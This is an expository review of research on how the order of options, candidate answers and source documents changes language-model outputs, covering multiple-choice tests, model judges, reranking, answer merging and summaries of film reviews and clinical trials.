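A test can be too easy to reveal order effects. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) used 24,000 calls to test four smaller or older commercial models on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in every order. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Below that range, other difficulties obscured the bias, and above it, there were too few wrong answers to show a pattern. Every leading model scores above the range on standard MMLU. Tamba concludes that finding no position bias there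 means it could not be measured, not that the models are unbiased.

Simple arithmetic shows why. If a model averages 97% over four positions, its errors at the four positions add up to only 12 percentage points, so the gap cannot exceed 12 points even if all the errors occur in one place. Flip rates have a ceiling as well. An answer that changes must be wrong in at least one ordering, so with an error rate $e$ and $K$ orderings per item,

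$$F_K \le K e$$

With six orderings and a 3% error rate, the flip rate can't exceed 18%. The same model might change its answer far more often on harder questions.

Li and colleagues used MMLU, so their small English gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 may partly reflect an easy test. That is not a complete explanation, since GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points on the Chinese version. Even an effect limited to hard questions would matter for summaries of conflicting evidence, which are not easy to write, though it would not harm someone who asks only easy questions.

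### Larger models and models that reason

Larger models within the same family usually flip less often. In Paruchuri and colleagues' audit, the mean flip rate of the Qwen3.5-VL models fell from 62% at 0.8 billion parameters to 40% at 4 billion and 31% at 27 billion. In another family, InternVL3.5, the mean rate barely changed, from 42% at 4 billion to 39% at 38 billion. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between ability and flip rate was about −0.95, so more able models almost always flipped less. The researchers caution against treating this as a law, because they estimated ability from the same answers that produced the flip rates and many of the models are closely related. Ability and flip rate are also linked by definition, since a model that gets a question right in every order has not flipped on it.

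The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias, on the basis of two DeepSeek models. Thinking made DeepSeek-V3.2's scores more even across positions in both the multiple-choice and the document tests. DeepSeek-V4's multiple-choice scores were already even without thinking, which slightly lowered its score. The researchers also examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. In 38% of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had not picked out the most relevant one. They found no clear reason for the rest. A model summarizing conflicting sources could fail in the same two ways.

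However, "immune" describes average scores, and individual answers still change. All six commercial models in Paruchuri and colleagues' audit ran with reasoning switched on, and their mean flip rates still ranged from 13% to 31%. When the researchers raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, its flip rate on difficult medical questions with reordered evidence fell from 41% to 28%. On the easier MMLU-Pro questions, where answers were already more stable, the flip rate stayed at about 11% whatever the limit.

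Reasoning doesn't always prevent a drop in average accuracy either. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a long prompt and filled the rest with other text. When the filler consisted of solved problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode lost no accuracy with the problem in the middle. When the filler consisted of unsolved problems, it lost 14 points in prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 22 points in prompts of about 60,000. Two newer models with thinking on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost up to 32 and 56 points respectively. Each condition had only 50 problems, but losses of this size are too large to be due to chance.

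This experiment moves the question rather than the evidence, which limits its relevance to document collections. A model surrounded by unanswered questions may solve the wrong one. In the first five models tested, 76% of wrong answers matched the correct answer to a neighbouring problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Repeating the problem at the end of prompts of about 8,000 tokens brought all nine models to within 4 points of their usual accuracy. The result is therefore compatible with Li and colleagues' document test, in which the question always came last. A person who places an instruction among many documents should expect worse results than that test's figures imply.

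None of these studies covers a flagship model released since September 2026. Order tests published in November 2026 used small or specialised models. *Maya a1* (2026), for example, tests a model built only to choose between given options. A version trained without shuffled options averaged 87% accuracy but changed its answer on 11.4% of 951 questions when the options were reordered. If the link between ability and stability holds, newer flagship models are probably steadier than the ones tested in May, but standard MMLU is now too easy to measure the difference.

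## Judging, ranking and combining candidate answers

People also use language models to compare or combine existing texts. A developer may ask a model which of two chatbot answers is better. A search company may have a model rank 20 results by relevance, and some systems have one model merge several other models' answers into one. In all three uses, the candidates usually appear in the prompt in an arbitrary order, which should not affect the outcome. Developers also use models to pick and score summaries, so order can affect a summary both when a model writes it and when a model assesses it.

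### Early tests of model judges

A judge is a model that assesses other models' output. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. Two answers can appear in only two orders, so running the judge again with the answers swapped covers both. Swap consistency is the share of pairs that receive the same verdict in both orders.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, measured position bias on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked three models to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 was inconsistent partly because it favoured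 the name "Assistant A", and its consistency rose to 56.2% when the assistants were renamed. The researchers made the test hard on purpose, since two answers from the same model are often about equally good.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had language models judge pairs of answers to 80 questions. When GPT-4 compared answers from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with ChatGPT's, swapping their order changed the result on 37 questions (46%). With ChatGPT as the judge, swapping changed the result on 66 (83%). GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second, even though the prompt told them not to let the order affect their judgment.

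GPT-4's verdicts show how this affects a win rate, the share of questions on which one model beats another. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| How the tester counts | Vicuna's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna's answer always first | 41 of 80 | 51.3% |
| Vicuna's answer always second | 19 of 80 | 23.8% |
| Both orders, averaged | 60 of 160 | 37.5% |
| Only wins in both orders | 12 to 19 of 80 | 15% to 24% |

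A tester who always put Vicuna first would report that it beat ChatGPT on most questions. The last row uses a stricter rule from Zheng and colleagues, who count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders and otherwise call a tie. The row gives a range because the published figures don't show how the wins overlap. Vicuna won 19 times in second place, so it can't have won in both orders on more than 19 questions. The 37 conflicting questions account for at most 37 of its 60 wins across the two orders. At least 23 wins must therefore come from questions it won in both orders, which requires at least 12 such questions. Averaging the two orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but it also hides that GPT-4's verdict changed with the order on almost half the questions.

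### Judges from 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent test, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons in both orders. They measured how far each judge's share of wins for one position was from one half. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap, 0.002, which is about 60 times smaller than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from the same family.

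This measure can miss reversals in the same way as an average accuracy can. Suppose a judge never declares a tie, and that it picks the first answer in both orders on a share $f$ of pairs and the second answer in both orders on a share $s$. Every other pair gives each position one win, so

$$\text{position bias} = \frac{|f - s|}{2}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = f + s$$

If $f$ and $s$ are both 20%, the bias is zero although 40% of verdicts depend on the order. The flip rate is at least twice the bias, so at least a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts would have flipped, given its bias of 0.125. We can infer almost nothing about Claude Opus 4.6's flip rate from its bias of 0.004.

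*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often the order of two summaries changes which one a judge prefers. Three judges, at temperature 0, chose the better summary in each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written summaries of news articles. The table shows how many of the 1,000 verdicts depended on the order, and in what way.

| Judge | Verdict changed | First summary won both times | Second summary won both times | Tie in one order only |
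|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict in both orders for fewer than one in ten pairs of news summaries. Its position bias was much smaller, at 0.041, in Norman and colleagues' test of chatbot answers. The prompt for the news summaries required a single letter with no reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

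Even the direction of the bias can change with the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked six small judge models to compare school reading texts for ease of understanding and student essays for quality. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it had favoured the first text in 97% of cases for reading texts but only 3% for essays. GPT-4o-mini's bias also changed direction. It favoured the second news summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the answer shown first won most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. A correction worked out on one task may therefore make the bias worse on another.

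Server noise explains some changed verdicts, but in at least one test it explained none. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open judges on their own hardware. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge. On the full set of 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is objectively correct, swapping flipped 31.5% to 50.4% of verdicts. The original-order verdict was right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict did not flip and on 47% to 51% of those where it did, which is about the accuracy of random guessing.

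Commercial services can be much noisier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges at temperature 0 gave mixed verdicts on about 21% and 7.5% of items across repeated runs on the same input. Reversing the answers did not change which model won overall. Similarly, in *AgentLens* (2026), which has a model review pairs of coding agents, all five metrics kept the same direction after a swap. Both swap results describe totals rather than individual verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are also several releases old, so the best current judges may do better than these figures suggest.

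### Why close pairs reverse

Zhang, Meng and colleagues use a simple model of a judge that makes the reason easy to see. Let $\theta$ be the judge's view of how much better answer A is than answer B, and $\beta$ its bias towards the first position. The log-odds that it picks A over B are

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \begin{cases} 2\theta + 2\beta & \text{if A comes first} \\ 2\theta - 2\beta & \text{if A comes second} \end{cases}$$

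When the bias is larger than the difference in quality, the summary more likely to win depends on the order. Their estimate of $\beta$ for GPT-4o-mini was −0.57, a moderate preference for the second summary. If A is slightly better, with $\theta = 0.3$, this judge picks it over B 37% of the time when A comes first and 85% when it comes second. If A is far better, with $\theta = 2$, the figures are 95% and 99%, so the bias rarely changes the result. Their estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was −2.35, so strong a bias that this judge would probably pick B when A comes first, even with $\theta = 2$.

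The early studies had already found this pattern. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when Zheng and colleagues had it compare GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. Brocai and Becker measured it with human ratings, which allowed them to sort pairs of texts by how far apart people had placed them. These are their consistency figures for the reading texts, for the closest and the most distant quarter of pairs:

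| Judge | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% |

They argue that reversals on close pairs therefore matter less than the literature implies. If someone is ranking 200 texts, inconsistent judgments on neighbours do little harm, because either order is nearly right. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs, yet the ranking built from its judgments correlated with the human ranking at 0.68, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy correlated strongly with consistency on distant pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on close pairs (0.25).

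This is a good argument about rankings built from many comparisons in both orders. It doesn't help a tester who always puts the same system's answers first, because nearly all the close calls will then favor one system instead of cancelling out. It also doesn't help someone who needs a verdict on one close pair.

### Ranking a list

Comparing every pair is slow, so many search and recommendation systems use listwise reranking, in which the model sees all the candidates at once and ranks them. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) reports that the input order can change the scores, which of two items the model prefers, and the final ranking. The paper concludes that evening out the average advantage of each position isn't enough to make a ranking reliable.

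No test can cover every order of a list of 20 candidates. One shortcut is to try two orders and trust the ranking if they agree. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, September 2026) tested whether disagreement between a few orders predicts disagreement between others. Two open 7-billion-parameter models ranked lists of 20 films or videos for recommendation, and each list was shown in eight fixed orders. Each item kept its letter label when it moved, so only its position changed.

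Du turned each ranking into a list of numbers $x$, giving an item $1/\log_2(1+\text{rank})$ if it came in the top ten and zero otherwise. The instability over $m$ orders is the average squared distance of these lists from their mean:

$$V_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \big\lVert x^{(s)} - \bar{x} \big\rVert^2$$

He then tested whether the lists that looked unstable over two orders also looked unstable over four. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.72 when the four orders included the original two, but only −0.06 to 0.28 when all four were new.

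The high figures arise largely from counting the same measurements twice. If $A$ and $B$ are two pairs of orders with mean rankings $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, then the instability over all four is

$$V_4 = \tfrac{1}{2}V_2(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}V_2(B) + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

so the two-order score is itself part of the four-order score. Testing four orders instead of two at the start clearly improved the prediction for fresh orders in only one of the four combinations, where the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

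The two-order score partly predicted how far combining the rankings from four new orders would move the ranking (correlations of 0.14 to 0.43). It did not predict whether the ranking would improve, which Du measured by whether popular and less popular items appeared in proportion to their relevance. On average, combining helped for films and hurt for videos. The study covers only two small, older models and no search passages, so larger models may behave differently. Still, it does not support treating agreement between two orders as a guarantee that other orders would agree.

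### Merging several models' answers

Merging is closer to summarizing a collection, because the model has to reconcile conflicting texts. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), several models called proposers each answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. Another model, the summarizer, reads their responses and gives a final answer. In one experiment, the researchers used five proposers of very different accuracy, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ordered the responses from the least to the most accurate proposer, in reverse, or at random. They also varied whether the prompt stated each proposer's accuracy. The table gives the summarizer's accuracy, in percent, on competition mathematics (AIME), causal reasoning (CLadder) and expert-level questions (MMLU-Pro).

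| Order of proposers | Accuracies stated | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate last | No | 52.4 | 80.6 | 40.6 |
| Most accurate first | No | 50.0 | 79.2 | 38.5 |
| Random | No | 49.8 | 79.8 | 40.1 |
| Most accurate last | Yes | 52.6 | 77.3 | 44.9 |
| Most accurate first | Yes | 49.6 | 75.9 | 44.9 |
| Random | Yes | 53.8 | 77.4 | 44.8 |

Putting the most accurate proposer last instead of first raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points when the prompt did not state the proposers' accuracies. The researchers interpret this as recency bias, which is plausible but thinly supported. The differences are small and reported without margins of error, and because they are averages, they don't show how many individual answers changed. Recency alone would also place random order between the two sorted orders, but on AIME random order was the worst of the three without the accuracies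 and the best with them. On MMLU-Pro, stating the accuracies removed the difference between the two sorted orders, which suggests that telling the model how reliable each proposer is can sometimes replace whatever it was inferring from position.

### Choosing and scoring summaries

Two summaries of the same reviews by the same model are a close pair, the kind on which a judge's verdicts are least stable. Comparing them in both orders takes one extra call and shows whether the judge picks the same summary each time. If it doesn't, the result should be reported as a tie. Repeating the comparison in one order doesn't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect, despite having the two largest position biases of the 21 judges.

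Always showing the two systems' summaries in the same order is the worst way to compare summarizing systems. On 794 of the 1,000 pairs in the news-summary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second, even after the order was swapped. A developer who always put the new system's summaries second would have seen it win at least 79% of comparisons, and reversing the order would have given the old system at least 79% instead. Because the bias varies so much with the task and probably with the prompt, a judge's record on chatbot answers is weak evidence of how it will treat summaries. Having it judge a sample of one's own pairs in both orders is a better check.

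Comparing every pair of ten candidate summaries in both orders takes 90 model calls. Ranking all ten at once takes one call but tests only one order. Scoring each summary alone removes the effect of candidate order, although Zheng and colleagues warn that separate scores may miss small differences. When a judge checks a summary against a long collection, the position of the supporting passages may also affect its judgment.

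A verdict that stays the same after the swap can still be wrong, as 31% to 40% of such verdicts were in Shaik and colleagues' test. If all ten summaries were written from the documents in the same order, they may also share a conclusion that another order would have changed. Even a perfect judge could then only pick the best-written summary that reaches that conclusion.

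## Film reviews and clinical trials summarised in many orders

DeYoung and colleagues ran the fullest test so far of whether reordering the inputs changes a summary's conclusion. They gave 15 summarisers the same film reviews or clinical trials in many random orders and compared the conclusions. They released the study in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2024, so even the newest model they tested, GPT-4, is now several generations old.

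### What a correct summary would convey

Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects film reviews, has a staff member write a short meta-review of each film from what the critics wrote. The site also gives each film a Tomatometer score, the percentage of its reviews that are positive. A good meta-review should match that score, so a film at 90% should get a much warmer one than a film at 30%. The dataset has 9,095 films and about 244,000 reviews. An average film has about 27 reviews of some 30 tokens each, or about 820 tokens in total. That is little more than a page, so the length of the input would not explain any effect of order.

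The medical data come from Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation that publishes systematic reviews. DeYoung and colleagues used about 2,600 of these reviews, covering 16,500 trials. Each has a written summary and a meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the trials' results. In the simplest kind, the combined effect is a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

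Here $\theta_i$ is the effect that trial $i$ measured and $\sigma_i$ is its standard error, so precise trials count for more. The standard error of the result is $1/\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}$. By convention, an effect is significant if it lies more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to $p < 0.05$.

The combined result can differ from the result of every individual trial. Suppose three trials each find an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. Each effect is 1.5 standard errors from zero, so no trial is significant on its own ($p = 0.13$). Combining them leaves the effect at 0.3 but reduces the standard error to $0.2/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.12. The combined effect is 2.6 standard errors from zero, which is significant ($p = 0.009$), but a summariser that only counted significant trials would report that all three had failed.

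### Reading the verdict from the text

Testing thousands of summaries requires software that can identify each one's conclusion. For films, DeYoung and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to score how favourable a text is on a scale from 0 to 1. On the human-written meta-reviews, its scores had a correlation of 0.836 with the Tomatometer and a mean squared error of 0.022, or a typical error of about 0.15. This is accurate enough to distinguish a hit from a flop but not to detect small shifts in tone.

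The tool's scores also depend on wording. DeYoung and colleagues list five machine-written summaries of the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*. All five contain some praise and more criticism, and a reader would probably get the same verdict from each, but their scores range from 0.24 to 0.43. So some of the spread between orders must come from changes in phrasing rather than verdict.

The medical tool is much weaker. RobotReviewer, an existing program, classifies a text by whether it reports a significant effect. On the human-written Cochrane summaries, its classification matched the meta-analysis result 68.6% of the time. Only 31.4% of the meta-analyses in the development set (the data researchers use for testing during a project) found a significant effect, so a tool that classified every summary as "not significant" would also have scored 68.6%.

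RobotReviewer scored 0.577 on macro-averaged F1, a measure that gives equal weight to the two possible answers and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Always answering "not significant" would score about 0.41, so RobotReviewer's answers contain some real information, but not much.

In one of the paper's examples, two trials tested ibuprofen for migraine in children, and the meta-analysis found a significant effect. The Cochrane summary says that ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom" but calls the evidence low quality. RobotReviewer nevertheless classed the summary as reporting no significant difference. The program may have misread the summary, or it may have picked up the summary's caution, which a significance test does not measure.

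### A hundred orders per collection

DeYoung and colleagues fine-tuned most of the summarisers, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task. These included Pegasus, LED, several sizes of T5 and Flan-T5, and PRIMERA, a model designed for multi-document summarisation. They also tested four older systems for summarising opinions (QT, PlanSum, AceSum and REFLECT) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which they gave instructions and one worked example.

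The researchers shuffled each collection 100 times and had each model summarise every arrangement. To save money, they gave GPT-4 only 100 collections in ten orders each, which still cost about $500.

For films, most models' summaries showed "a relatively wide spread" of sentiment around each film's average. The researchers show this spread only in a graph, without a standard deviation, so it is hard to say how far a typical summary was from the average. Because the sentiment tool's scores change with wording, the verdicts themselves probably varied less than the graph suggests.

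For trials, the researchers computed the entropy of the conclusions only for collections whose meta-analysis had found a significant effect, about 113 of the 360 in the development set. For most models, many collections had an entropy above zero, meaning that RobotReviewer classified the summary as reporting an effect for some orders of the same trials and no effect for others.

These collections averaged only 3.4 trials after the researchers left out any longer than about 4,000 tokens, so that T5 could read the rest. Three trials have only 6 possible orders and four have 24, so 100 shuffles must have repeated the same few arrangements many times. Even so few arrangements were enough to change a summary's apparent conclusion. But the test provides little evidence about a review of 20 trials, which has far more possible orders and in which each trial has less influence.

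The order of the reviews could not change QT's summaries. QT is an extractive system, so it copies sentences from the reviews instead of writing new ones. It converts each sentence to a numerical code, groups similar sentences and picks representative ones from the groups. None of these steps depends on a sentence's position. The sentiment of its film summaries still matched the Tomatometer about as well as that of the best fine-tuned model, with a correlation of 0.788, but their wording was much further from that of the human meta-reviews.

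PlanSum also varied little on the trials, probably because nearly all its summaries read as "no significant effect". Its accuracy was 68.3% and its macro-averaged F1 was 0.414, almost exactly what a summariser would score if its summaries always read that way.

GPT-4 varied less than most of the other models. DeYoung and colleagues plausibly attribute this to its better overall quality, but their test can't show how much of its remaining variation came from order. They report no repeated runs in the same order, and they give GPT-4's temperature only for a different experiment, where it was 0.6. If they used a similar setting here, random sampling alone would have produced different summaries. Order is the likely cause of nearly all the variation in the fine-tuned models, because they ran on the researchers' own hardware and used beam search, which looks for the most probable text instead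 of sampling at random.

Using only ten orders, by contrast, makes GPT-4 look steadier, because ten orders can easily miss a rare reversal that 100 would catch. GPT-4 probably was steadier than the fine-tuned models, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### Removing some of the evidence

To check that summaries change when the evidence does, DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and removed 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on until none were left, then did the same with the negative reviews. The sentiment of human-written meta-reviews changes by the same amount as the critics' average sentiment. The sentiment of the models' summaries changed less, and tended to jump between favourable and unfavourable instead of moving gradually.

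This jumping may help explain the order effect. If a model has roughly two modes, praise and criticism, then a film with evenly divided reviews is close to the point where the model switches between them. A small change, such as which review comes first, could then determine whether the summary is positive or negative.

For the medical data, the researchers took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed trials to reverse the result of the meta-analysis. The table compares performance on the full and reduced collections. Performance on films is the correlation between the sentiment of the summary and that of the reviews, and performance on trials is how often the summary's apparent conclusion matched the meta-analysis.

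| Summariser | Films, all reviews | Films, some removed | Trials, all | Trials, some removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 64% | 53% |
| QT | 0.79 | 0.80 | not tested | not tested |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.78 | 0.74 | 61% | 65% |
| PRIMERA | 0.78 | 0.76 | 64% | 68% |
| LED | 0.74 | 0.72 | 63% | 68% |
| Pegasus | 0.73 | 0.71 | 71% | 68% |
| PlanSum | 0.51 | 0.50 | 68% | 74% |

The medical columns are hard to interpret because RobotReviewer is weak and the share of significant results differs between the two sets. PlanSum has the best score in the last column, though its summaries seem to report no effect almost regardless of what the trials found.

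When given all the reviews, GPT-4 followed the critics' verdict more closely than the other models and even the human meta-reviews, but its performance fell the most when some reviews were missing. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original summaries during training. GPT-4's prompt also included the film's title. A model that learned in training that *Gigli* was a famous flop can produce a suitable verdict from any selection of reviews, in any order. Some of GPT-4's consistency under reordering may therefore have come from what it learned about the films in training rather than from how it processed the reviews.

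Responding too much to order and too little to content is worse than either fault alone. Suppose that a summary's sentiment is

$$s = a + b\,x + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the critics' average, $b$ is how strongly the summary responds to it, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shift due to the order, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If two films' true averages differ by $\Delta$, the worse film gets the more favourable summary with probability

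$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{b\,\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. These are the results for two films that differ by 0.2, with illustrative values of $b$ and $\sigma$:

| Response to content ($b$) | Spread due to order ($\sigma$) | Chance of ranking the films wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 24% |

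A summariser that only responds too weakly to content still ranks the films correctly, and a reader who knows about the weakness can correct for it. When input order also shifts the results at random, halving the response to content triples the rate of mistakes. The same problem affects anyone who updates a medical summary after a new trial. If the conclusion changes, the cause may be the new trial or the new order of the inputs. If it stays the same, the model may have given the new trial too little weight.

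### Five datasets where average scores hardly moved

In *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, Giorgi, Soldaini and colleagues (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that summarisers are insensitive to document order. They mainly studied what happens when a search engine supplies the documents and makes mistakes, and they simulated a wrong order as one of those mistakes. They shuffled the documents at random and, in a separate test, put the ones most similar to the human-written summary first.

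They scored the results mainly with ROUGE, which rates a summary from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. Multi-News and WCEP-10 contain news articles, Multi-XScience contains scientific abstracts, and MS^2 and Cochrane contain medical studies.

| Dataset | Summariser | Score in original order | Change when shuffled | Change when most similar came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
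| Multi-News | PRIMERA | 31.66 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Multi-News | Pegasus | 31.23 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| WCEP-10 | PRIMERA | 35.50 | −0.86 | +0.11 |
| WCEP-10 | LSG-BART | 35.76 | −0.98 | −0.18 |
| Multi-XScience | PRIMERA | 18.31 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| MS^2 | LED | 19.66 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Cochrane | LED | 17.39 | −0.41 | −0.32 |

Only the two losses from shuffling WCEP-10 were statistically significant. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that this is because the documents in WCEP-10 are partly sorted by relevance. Models trained on them may have learned to give more weight to the early documents, which no longer helps after shuffling. If so, part of a model's order sensitivity comes from its training data, where it was useful.

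The two studies disagree because of their measurements rather than their choice of models and data. Both tested LED, PRIMERA and Pegasus, and both used Cochrane reviews.

Giorgi and colleagues compared averages, which can stay level while individual outputs change. Their own Cochrane result implies that individual scores did change. A loss of 0.41 points over 470 reviews would have been significant if shuffling had affected every review by a similar amount. In a paired t-test with $n$ reviews, an average change $\bar{d}$ misses significance at the 1% level only if the standard deviation $s$ of the individual changes is large enough:

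$$s > \frac{|\bar{d}|\sqrt{n}}{2.59} = \frac{0.41 \times \sqrt{470}}{2.59} \approx 3.4$$

So the changes in individual reviews' scores must have had a standard deviation of at least 3.4 points, about a fifth of the average score. When DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the inputs, they saw directly that ROUGE scores also varied around each collection's average.

ROUGE is also a poor measure of whether a summary reaches the right conclusion. If the human summary is "the drug reduces pain in children", then "the drug never reduces pain in children" scores 92 on single-word overlap because it contains all six words. "Ibuprofen helps young migraine patients" scores 0 because it shares none of them. Shuffling the inputs could therefore reverse the conclusion of a medical summary and barely change its score.

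Giorgi and colleagues also show this with real data. Each MS^2 review comes with a background section that introduces the medical question. Using that section as the summary, without looking at any of the studies, scored within 0.2 points of the best model. The measure barely distinguishes a summary of the evidence from an introduction written without it, so it can't show whether reordering the studies changed the conclusion.

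When Giorgi and colleagues removed documents, starting with those least similar to the human summary, scores fell surprisingly little until more than 60% of the documents were gone. Either the models used only a few of the documents, or the human summaries covered only a few. The first explanation would fit DeYoung and colleagues' finding that summaries change too little when reviews are removed.

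Giorgi and colleagues' finding is therefore reassuring about average scores, unless the model was trained on sorted documents. But it provides little evidence about whether any one summary would reach the same conclusion if its source documents were reordered.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, September 2026) has the same limitation. The researchers had models write meta-reviews of academic papers, in which an editor or conference chair weighs up what several reviewers said. Their system extracts the reviewers' opinions, rates how well supported each one is, and gives the model a list of the opinions with their ratings, best-supported first. On 100 papers, sorting the list instead of shuffling it raised the average ROUGE score for single words from 28.94 to 29.15. Attaching the ratings raised it by 1.12 points, about five times as much.

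A gain of 0.21 points could easily be due to chance, because the model ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the sample was small. On the same papers, using a different model to rate the opinions changed the score by up to 0.19. Stating each opinion's reliability helped much more than placing the reliable opinions first.

### Newer tests on medical evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated DeYoung and colleagues' reordering test with current models and clinical trials. The closest recent experiment is in *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026), which shares its main title with a separate paper. It used 920 yes/no health questions from *HealthContradict* (2025), a benchmark that pairs each question with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered each question twice, with the pages in opposite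 orders. The researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly instead of generating text, so random sampling did not affect the results.

The first three columns of figures come from the study. The last can be calculated from them, because the changes that favoured the first page and those that favoured the second add up to the flip rate, and the difference between them is the gap in accuracy.

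| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, correct page second | Answers that changed | Share of changes that favoured the first page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% | 96% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% | 59% |

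All six models did better when the correct page came first, though for Qwen3.5-9B the difference was too small to rule out chance. That model still changed its answer on one question in nine, favouring the first page about as often as the second. Correcting for a bias towards the first page would therefore fix most of Qwen3-8B's changed answers but few of Qwen3.5-9B's.

The models averaged 82.4% with no pages. With both pages, they averaged 82.5% when the correct one came first and 71.4% when it came second. Conflicting evidence therefore did not help on average even in the better order, and in the worse order it lowered the average by 11 points.

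The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer depended on the order of the documents. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of almost 100% in one order and almost 0% in the other. Newer systems may do better, since models of this size are well behind the leading ones and the researchers switched off reasoning in the two Qwen models that use it by default. The task is also simpler than summarising trials, because it involves only two documents, one of which is wrong.

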